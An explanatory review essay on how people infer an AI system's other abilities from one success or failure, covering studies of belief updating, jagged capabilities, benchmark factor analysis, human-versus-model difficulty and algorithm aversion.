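The broad model has a lower success rate but gives twice as many right answers. Whether people are worse off with it depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and an unasked question counts for nothing, the broad model is worse only when $c$ is greater than 1. For brainstorming, where a bad idea might lose a tenth of a point, it scores 190 points against the narrow model's 100. If each mistake loses ten points, as it might with medical advice, the broad model scores −800. People who knew about the gap would skip single-variable calculus and score 200 points whatever the value of $c$, so the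 misjudgment loses $100c$ points.

The same $c$ determines how confident a person should be before using a model at all. If the model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, using it is worth $p - (1-p)c$ on average, which is positive when $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$. That threshold is 50% when $c$ is 1, 90% when $c$ is 9 and 99% when $c$ is 99.

A more capable broad model can still be worth less than the narrow one, but only at higher stakes. If the broad model learned to answer 90 of the 100 single-variable questions, it would be worth $290 - 10c$, and the narrow model would be worth more only when $c$ was above 19.

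### How people generalize from one answer

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments through Prolific to find out how people generalize. Participants read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

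In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimate. This is often sensible, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people make inferences only between abilities they see as related, such as maths and physics. To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to pick out pairs likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. The full set of judgments therefore overstates how often people generalize.

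BERT also learned to predict fairly well whether a person's belief would change, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that used only whether the observed answer was right scored 0.60. People evidently generalize similarly enough that software can learn the pattern from the text of the questions.

For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a belief would change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. This is compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that difficulty mattered more after a success than after a failure, because BERT predicted how often beliefs change, while Dreyfuss and Raux measured how the size of the change depends on difficulty. A person who already expects a right answer also has little reason to react to one.

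A small follow-up study suggests that these habits work better for judging people than for judging machines. Participants judged answers to high-school chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. Their confidence tracked the actual results more closely when the answers came from people. The comparison rests on 585 judgments and only 15 human test-takers.

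### GPT-4 when mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues then asked how well people's expectations would fit eight models available at the time. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the person's belief that the model will be right, the score for one question is

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Someone who is 70% confident earns 0.7 if the model is right. If it is wrong, the score is the remaining 0.3 multiplied by $\alpha$, which plays the same role as the cost $c$ above. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for a better fit. They labelled each value of $\alpha$ by the confidence threshold it implies. Four of the eight models show the pattern:

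| Confidence threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 was the best at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%, where Alpaca, one of the smallest, came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, leading people to use them for questions the models cannot answer.

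The beliefs in this test are BERT's estimates, not people's own reports. Given whether a model had answered one question correctly, BERT predicted what a person would then expect on another. The survey never named a model, so a model could affect these estimates only through the answers people saw. GPT-4 gave more correct answers, which raised expectations overall, including on the questions it got wrong. This plausibly explains how a capable model misleads people, but it leaves out anything they have heard about GPT-4 elsewhere.

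The high-stakes difference is also small. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly reflects how much people would doubt the wrong answers. A score of around 0.38 implies an average confidence in those answers of a little over 60%, and the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is about one percentage point. The researchers used 500 sampled pairs and give no margin of error for the scores. GPT-4 also ranked last at the 99% threshold under a different scoring rule.

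The score also does not reflect what a cautious person would do, since someone who insisted on 99% certainty would not use an answer they were 60% sure of. The result supports the narrower claim that, among models from 2023 and early 2024, greater model skill did not make people better at doubting wrong answers.

### After many answers

Vafa and colleagues showed people a single answer, but regular users see many. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people through 30 rounds with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task in random order. In each round, they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct solution.

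Participants' beliefs about the AI carried over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three tasks and people could reasonably expect some connection, although expecting one misled them in this experiment.

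People revised these beliefs in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, would imply given their starting expectations.

People in the experiment also tended to act on their beliefs. Their odds of delegating to the AI were about a fifth higher with each ten extra points of belief in it, and about a seventh lower with each ten extra points of confidence in themselves.

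### When people know only the average

The calculus example is about using a model too much, but the same ignorance can also lead people to use it too little. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) considers a user who knows how good a system is on average but not where it fails. It compares the system to a bridge whose pylons represent its knowledge, with spans of 2 and 8 metres between them. The average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. Someone who will tolerate an average of up to 6 metres should stay off the bridge, although the 5-metre average makes it look safe.

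Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the average span underfoot to 3.4 metres. The long spans are still four times the length of the short ones, but this person can now cross without knowing where they are. Someone who could see the pylons would have used the short spans all along. In Gans's model, knowing where a system works therefore matters most when the system is not yet good enough to use blindly for the stakes involved. The model also implies that learning this from experience can be slow when there are many kinds of task.

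This theoretical argument assumes that tasks fall evenly along the bridge. Real users can choose tasks they expect to go well, and usage data suggest that they do. *Anthropic Economic Index* compared conversations from November 2025, mostly with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, to results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's fixed set of tasks, the model succeeded half the time at work that would take a person about 2 hours. The figure was about 3.5 hours among developers using it through their own software and about 19 hours among users of the Claude website.

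Anthropic gives two reasons for the difference: people bring tasks they are fairly confident will work, and they break long tasks into steps and correct the model along the way. The data do not separate these two effects, and the 19 hours is at best a rough figure because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Still, human choice can make a model perform better in use than on a test, the opposite of the calculus example.

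Experienced users do somewhat better still. In data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than that of newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, so part of the advantage seems to come from experienced users' choice of tasks. It was 4 points after also accounting for country, model and type of use. These users may have learned from experience, but people who had poor results may also have left before Anthropic collected the data.

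### Can people learn to foresee the errors?

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones can be harder to predict from what people find difficult. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models' error rates on exam questions with those of a nationwide group of test-takers. Extra reasoning made the small model Qwen3-VL-2B's errors track human difficulty more closely. For each ten-point rise in the human error rate, the model's rose by 8.8 points, compared with 4.4 without the extra reasoning. For leading models such as GPT-5.1, extra reasoning pushed errors below the human level and reduced the corresponding rise to less than 4 points. Some of that reduction is unavoidable, because a model that rarely fails on any question cannot fail much more often on hard ones.

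Asking a model to explain its answers does not seem to make its behavior much easier to predict. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If people choose tasks by how confident they feel, such explanations could lead them to use the model more without helping them avoid many more of its mistakes.

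Teaching people about specific weaknesses looks more promising. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) gave 20 people descriptions of where GPT-3.5 did well and badly. Afterwards, 18 were better at anticipating its failures. But on questions about moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions they did not fit. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They saw the same questions before and after the teaching, and the study had no untaught comparison group. An earlier study of similar teaching found no improvement in the answers people gave with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know not to trust the AI on a question and still be unable to answer it.

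Software may be better than people at predicting when a model will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can predict a model's success at maths and coding from its internal activity before it starts to answer. The difficulty they detect is specific to each model and differs systematically from what humans judge to be difficult. A program can use these predictions to send each question to a suitable model, so users don't need to know where each model fails.

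*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) proposes ranking models partly on how predictable they are. The benchmark pairs each model with a program that forecasts its failures. It then measures how many questions the program can let through while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%. In one example, a system that is right 50% of the time ranks above one that is right 66% of the time because its failures are easier to forecast. However, the forecasts come from trained programs, so a model could rank highly and still surprise the people using it.

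## What one success or failure really shows about an AI's other abilities

Judging an AI's other abilities by one success or failure is sometimes reasonable. For example, a model that beats its rivals on one benchmark will probably beat them on the next. But people often draw a different conclusion, that a model that can do something hard can also do something easy. This conclusion compares tasks for a single model instead of comparing models with one another. It can be false even when the same model wins on every benchmark, as these invented scores show.

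| Test | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 98% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| School arithmetic | 80% | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| Law exam | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Graduate chemistry | 10% | 55% | 75% | 95% |

Model C beats B and B beats A on every test, so the models rank the same in chemistry as they do at counting letters. Yet every model does best at chemistry, which people find hardest, and worst at counting letters, which people find easiest. Someone who saw C pass the chemistry test could safely predict that it would count letters better than A, but would be wrong to expect it to count them as well as a person does.

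### Models that do one thing well tend to do others well

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis to study why. This is a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain many related scores. A single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's scores.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text, together explained 82% of the variance. But 29 models are few for this kind of analysis, and the statistical fit was poor.

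In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, more than is usual in people. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of chance, and none covered spatial ability.

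More recent studies also find one dominant factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and for about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the factors can also change when researchers add new models.

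The strong general factor lets Epoch AI combine 41 benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. But the factor partly reflects differences in the models' ages. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmark rankings, and warns that comparing models released years apart raises such correlations, because old models rank low on almost everything. Rankings of models released around the same time correlate less. For instance, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trails it in software engineering.

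The reason the scores rise together also matters. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world they would be a poor guide to performance on a task that no developer had worked on.

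Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker factor. Models that score high on it are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all Claude models, hence the factor's name, "Claudiness". The pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, and suggests that training a model for one kind of work does not automatically make it excel at another.

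### Is what people find hard also hard for AI?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues ran the largest early test of whether models make more errors on questions that are harder for people. They gave 32 models five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, answering geography questions, answering science questions, and reformatting information. They rated each question's difficulty by how often people expected an average person to get it wrong.

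Models generally gave fewer correct answers as questions got harder for humans, but they still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, including the easy ones. GPT-4 made almost no mistakes on the easier science questions, but elsewhere its gains over GPT-3.5 were mainly on medium and hard questions. Human difficulty was therefore a reasonable guide to a model's average results, but a model could still get any particular easy question wrong.

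Dreyfuss and Raux found almost no such pattern in ChatGPT 3.5's results on school maths. The range of tasks may explain the difference, because the additions in the *Nature* study ran from one digit to 100 digits, a much wider range than school maths problems cover.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, ran a stricter test. They paired each easy question with a harder one that needed all the same steps and at least one more. For example, the easy question might be how many bedrooms two houses have if each house has three, and the harder one might be how many windows those bedrooms have if each bedroom has two. They then calculated how often a model that solved the harder question would also solve the easier one.

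| | GPT-4 Turbo, all easy questions | GPT-4 Turbo, after a hard success | Llama 2 7B, all easy questions | Llama 2 7B, after a hard success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 85.5% | 88.1% | 14.9% | 63.1% |
| Following instructions | 84.2% | 91.8% | 43.7% | 75.6% |
| Maths | 96.2% | 96.8% | 34.3% | 57.9% |

On average, GPT-4 Turbo missed about one easy question in 13 after solving the harder version. Some of these misses may have been due to chance. The table also shows that success on a hard question is more informative about a weak model. Solving the harder coding question raised Llama 2's expected score on the easier one by 48 percentage points, but GPT-4 Turbo's by less than three. Anyone who already knew GPT-4 Turbo's average score learned little from seeing it solve a hard problem.

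Studies of newer models find that the link between human difficulty and model accuracy depends on the task. In mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a moderate correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and models' accuracy. On the Korean exam questions in *KCSAT-ML*, the share of students who got a question wrong explained 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy when the models answered immediately and 18% when they reasoned first.

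*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested how well people and small models understood deliberately obscure computer code. The models trained to reason tended to struggle on the same tasks as people, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.47, while models trained to write code or follow instructions showed almost no such relationship. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday questions about cause and effect and found similar patterns of errors. But *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which looked at automated grading of short answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed on a question and how well models graded it.

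Extra reasoning can even cause failures on easier questions. Of the 204 easier questions, *KCSAT-ML* identifies 11 that Qwen3-VL-32B usually got right when it answered immediately but usually got wrong when it reasoned first. In some cases, a model abandoned the textbook method for a more elaborate one.

### Measuring what a task demands

Ranking tasks by how hard people find them combines many kinds of difficulty into one measure. A question may require obscure knowledge, a long chain of logic or an understanding of what someone else believes, and a model can be good at one of these and bad at another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore replace the single ranking with 18 scales, each measuring one kind of demand. GPT-4o used written criteria to rate 16,108 benchmark questions on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of a small human panel.

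A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2, and its 4 on the third scale doesn't help.

A program using these ratings predicted fairly well which questions each of 15 models would get right, scoring 0.84 where guessing would score 0.5. The score fell to 0.81 on kinds of task the program had not seen, and to 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Predictions based only on a model's average score would score 0.5, because the average is the same for every question.

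These results suggest that a success or failure best predicts performance on tasks that make the same demands. But predictions on new benchmarks were weaker for models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o1, at 0.71. The researchers think this is partly because their collection had too few questions hard enough to challenge them.

### Competence and performance

A result can also mislead about the ability being tested. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence (what speakers know about their language) from performance (how they use it on a given occasion). A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence without forgetting any grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), arguing that a fair comparison must allow for the different constraints on people and machines.

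A model's score can depend on whether it can work through a problem before answering. On the Korean exam questions, GPT-5.1 got 8.8% right with its reasoning switched off and 93.2% with it on. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model could not do school maths.

The wording of a question can matter too. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe how a model might fail when told to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed with "3913 + 92 =". The scoring can also matter. If a test combines ten simple sums into one question and requires all ten answers to be right, a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of the time.

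A failure may also be due to missing tools or another fault in the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the software that writes a model's prompts and runs its tools. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), a product's settings also affect which of a model's many possible answers the user sees.

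Successes can mislead too, most obviously when a model has already seen the answers. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Researchers can sometimes rule out memorization. *KCSAT-ML* found that GPT-5 did no worse on exam questions written after its training data ended. A model can also succeed by using a shortcut. An image classifier that seemed good at recognising malignant skin lesions was relying partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions.

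Memorization and a bad test format have opposite effects on what an observer can learn. Suppose a skilled system passes a fair test 90% of the time and an unskilled one passes 10% of the time, and an observer initially thinks a system is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Now suppose either that any system will pass half the questions from memory, or that a faulty format makes any system fail half its attempts.

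| Test | Chance of skill after a success | Chance of skill after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fair test | 90% | 10% |
| Half the questions memorized | 63% | 10% |
| Half the attempts spoiled by the format | 90% | 37% |

Memorizing a test's answers makes an AI's success weaker evidence of skill, but doesn't change how much a failure shows. A faulty test format has the opposite effect, weakening only the evidence from failures.

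### Judging AI by human standards

Anthropomorphism can lead people to assume that a high IQ score means the same thing for a chatbot as for a human. The Yale Review notes that tests made for people are based on the assumption that the person taking them has not memorized large parts of the internet. A score that predicts how well a person will do on other tasks may therefore not predict how well an AI will do on them.

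The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe an opposite error, which they call anthropocentric bias: applying human standards in a way that hides what an AI can do. An evaluator might overlook an obstacle that affects only the machine, or refuse to recognise an ability because the machine performs the task in an unfamiliar way.

Early comparisons suggested that language models handled sentences with several clauses nested inside one another worse than people did, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a short prompt with examples in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), they outperformed the people in the earlier experiments.

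Lin sees a similar pair of errors in popular descriptions of AI. Some people call a chatbot "just autocomplete" because of how it was trained, and others call it an emerging mind because of its real competence. Both descriptions treat one feature as if it were the whole system.

### Strawberry, the car wash and the bar exam

In 2024 many people noticed that leading chatbots often counted two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. An adult who made this mistake while looking at the word might have trouble reading or counting. But a language model processes text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so its input does not directly show how a word is spelled.

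The failure was good evidence that these models would struggle with other tasks involving the letters inside words, and GPT models in the *Nature* study did fail some very simple anagrams. But the failure was weak evidence about their ability to write code or explain a law, because those tasks rarely depend on counting letters.

Models that reason before answering, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2024, usually count letters correctly by spelling the word out first. A model could also have memorized the answer to this now-famous question, so a less familiar word makes a better test.

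Another question that spread online in early 2026 was whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to wash one's car. Several chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there too. Some models got it right, and some gave different answers on different attempts.

The mistake suggested that a model could follow a familiar pattern, that short trips are best made on foot, and overlook an unstated requirement. This was a reason to expect errors on other questions with misleading cues. Researchers at Apple had already found a similar weakness: models did substantially worse on maths problems when irrelevant details were added. In an example given by The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190.

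One wrong answer about a car wash did not show that a model could not plan, especially if it got the question right on another attempt. In November 2026, Mollick thought the newest Claude model's lapses were no longer simple errors, which suggests that such failures have become rarer. But as with "strawberry", a correct answer to the original question is weak evidence that they have. New questions with the same kind of trap would be a better test.

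The best-known success is GPT-4's result on the bar exam, which American lawyers must usually pass before they can practise. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version with a score in about the top 10% of test-takers. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), found that those test-takers included many people who had failed before. He estimated that, against a more typical group, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays.

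Even the lower figures showed that GPT-4 knew a good deal of law and could apply it to exam questions, but not that it could interview a client, notice a missing document or manage a case for months. Human candidates who pass have usually also spent years at law school and dealing with other people, so their pass can be evidence of skills the exam does not test directly.

An AI passing a law exam would no longer be surprising, and tests based on professional work are more informative about current models. GPT-6.2 Astra led on GDPx, which includes legal tasks. That is better evidence than an exam result that the model would be useful to a lawyer, though it does not show that the model could run a case alone.

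### When a single observation is informative

A single result is informative about another ability if a system with that ability would be much more likely, or much less likely, to produce the result than a system without it. The ratio to consider is

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{has the other ability})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{lacks the other ability})}$$

If a success or failure is about equally likely whether or not an AI has some other ability, it should barely change anyone's estimate of that ability. Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" was much less likely for a model that could solve anagrams than for one that couldn't, so the mistake was evidence of weakness at anagrams. It was about equally likely whether or not the model knew the law, so it was little evidence about legal knowledge.

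Observers usually cannot calculate this ratio exactly, but they can ask whether the two tasks require the same abilities, and whether memorization, wording, missing tools or chance could explain the result. A model that solves a new problem it could not have memorized or guessed can solve that kind of problem at least some of the time. If a model fails once, a sensible next step is to reword the question, provide the usual tools and try again.

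## Algorithm aversion: rejecting a system after seeing it fail

Some people who see an AI system fail do not try it again and instead rely on their own judgment or another person's, even when the system would serve them better. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human judge to an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

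In most of this research, the algorithm is a statistical formula that predicts one kind of outcome, such as students' grades. Such formulas tend to predict better than people do, with an average advantage of 10% in a 2000 review of 136 studies. There is less evidence on whether people treat chatbots the same way.

### When avoiding an algorithm is a bias

Researchers define algorithm aversion in different ways. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) describe it as a general preference for recommendations or predictions from humans. But this preference is a bias only if people know, or could find out, that the algorithm does better. A patient who turns down a diagnosis from a new program with no published results is being careful. The same refusal is harder to defend if the hospital can show that the program makes half as many mistakes as its doctors on similar cases.

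Some people would still refuse to use an algorithm with a good track record, because they dislike dealing with machines or want more certainty than others do. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues distinguish how well people expect an algorithm to perform from how much trust they need before they will use it. A good track record should raise their expectations, but it may not change how much trust they need.

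Others object to algorithms on moral grounds. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reviews research in which people rejected algorithms in medicine, criminal justice and the military even when the algorithms agreed with human decision-makers and produced good outcomes. Someone who thinks no machine should sentence a person to prison may still judge the machine's abilities accurately.

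### Betting on a forecast

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies to test whether people avoid algorithms that would earn them more money. Participants in the studies bet on forecasts. In the first study, 361 people acted as a business school admissions officer. They saw information about real applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates, in percentiles. A statistical model predicted the ranks from the same information.

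One group first saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants alongside the true results. Another group made their own forecasts and then saw the true results, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

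Two of the later studies used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants bet on a single forecast, which paid $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each place it was off. In the larger of these studies, with 1,036 people, seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to choose it. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data, gives the numbers:

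| What participants saw first | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Only their own | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Only the model's | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

People who had seen both were about 16 percentage points less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts. If about half the participants in the other studies chose the model, the published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 points in the first admissions study and 13 in the smaller airline study. In another admissions study, the gap was about 24 points even though participants chose between the model and a different person's forecasts. Pride in one's own judgment therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

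The model was more accurate in every study. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even this 83% were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts, although in the smaller airline study this difference could have been due to chance.

The gap was smallest where the model's advantage was largest. In the airline task, people's average error was 8.3 places, about twice the model's 4.4. In the first admissions study, people's average error was 26.7 percentiles and the model's was 23.1. But the airline participants came from an online platform and the others from a university laboratory, so the size of the advantage may not explain the smaller gap. Still, an average error of 23 percentiles looks poor unless one compares it with people's error on the same task.

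### Were participants wrong to lose confidence?

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants in the first study to estimate how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. The bonuses reflect the actual rates. The model would have earned an average of $1.78 out of $10, and the participants $1.38.

| | Model | Participants themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who saw neither | 47% | 37% |
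| Estimate by people who saw only the model | 28% | 33% |
| Estimate by people who saw both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate | 18% | 14% |

People had expected far too much of the model, so it was reasonable for them to lose confidence in it. Those who saw only its mistakes also had a decent reason to bet on themselves, since nothing had corrected their inflated view of their own skill.

The choices of people who saw both are harder to justify. Most bet on themselves, even though on average they still thought the model was slightly better. Individual estimates may have varied a lot, and participants gave them after betting. But across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model's forecasts.

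Participants also learned less from human errors than from the model's. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that compared the groups, but seeing a human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the humans made larger errors.

The airline study is evidence against an older explanation, that people want perfection and believe only a human can achieve it. People in the control group expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to place 17 right themselves. The model actually placed 6 right, and the people placed 2. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, seeing its errors reduced the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

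### A little control goes a long way

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some participants change the model's forecasts. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, after reading that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

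How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second study of 816 people, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to ten percentiles, 71% when the limit was five and 68% when it was two, compared with 47% when they couldn't adjust them at all. People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

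Some of this preference for forecasts that people can change has little to do with algorithms. In a supplementary study, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could change them. They may simply want to be able to correct any source they expect to be wrong occasionally.

Someone using a chatbot to draft a letter has this kind of control, because they can edit the draft or ask for another. Aversion may therefore be weaker in everyday chatbot use than in experiments that require an all-or-nothing choice. This may not hold when people judge whether AI in general is any good, because they have no output to adjust.

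### Different tasks and repeated experiments

People's trust in algorithms also depends on the task. In 2019 Castelo and colleagues asked people how much they would trust an algorithm or a human expert with each of 26 tasks, such as estimating air traffic or recommending music. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) report in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* that participants trusted the human more on 77% of the tasks. According to the literature review in Longoni, Cian and Kyung's *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), people resist algorithms partly because they think them unfit for subjective tasks, and accept them more readily when objectivity matters.

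These ratings do not show bias in the strict sense, which would require that people turned down an algorithm they knew to be better. Bo and colleagues also point out that what people say they trust often differs from what they choose.

Forecasting studies provide fairly good evidence that errors reduce trust in algorithms more than trust in people, but the results vary. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study as a direct repeat of the smaller one because some similar earlier studies had produced weaker results. The reanalysis matched their published figures for that study, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't show how new participants would behave. Longoni and colleagues cite other experiments in which people lost faith in an algorithm faster than in a human adviser, unless the algorithm could learn.

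At least one study of systems described as AI found otherwise. Herold and colleagues showed participants identical track records from an AI and a human forecaster, and participants reacted about as strongly to one as to the other. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, note that researchers now dispute whether people hesitate to use algorithms by default. The airline study fits that doubt, since a slight majority of people who had seen no forecasts chose the model.

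### From one algorithm to another

People can lose faith in one AI system without dismissing AI as a whole. The closest experimental parallel to that broader dismissal is what Longoni and colleagues call algorithmic transference. They found that people generalize one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalize one person's failure to other people.

In their first study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and half that a person had. Participants then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, would get the same job wrong in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Similar gaps appeared in a nationally representative sample and among people who had trained or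 worked in computing or technology.

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants. They attribute the effect to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. In one study, participants rated how similar algorithms doing this kind of work are to each other at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing it. The effect did not depend on participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI. In another study, some participants read that the states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision also removed the effect.

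Participants who read about an algorithm's failure said they were less willing to apply for benefits from an agency that used one, by about half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. Yet other research that Longoni and colleagues cite found that people blame a company less for harm when an algorithm caused it. Apparently, people can be more forgiving when an algorithm fails and still expect the next one to fail.

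Every group in the main experiments read about a failure, so part of the gap could reflect an existing belief that algorithms are worse at this work, although the contractor study suggests that perceived similarity also plays a part. Several stories also described much more than one mistake. In some, most of a state's calculations were wrong, which is a better reason for suspicion than a chatbot's bad advice about a car wash. The second system always did much the same job as the first, so the studies do not show that people who see an algorithm miscalculate benefits also expect it to translate badly.

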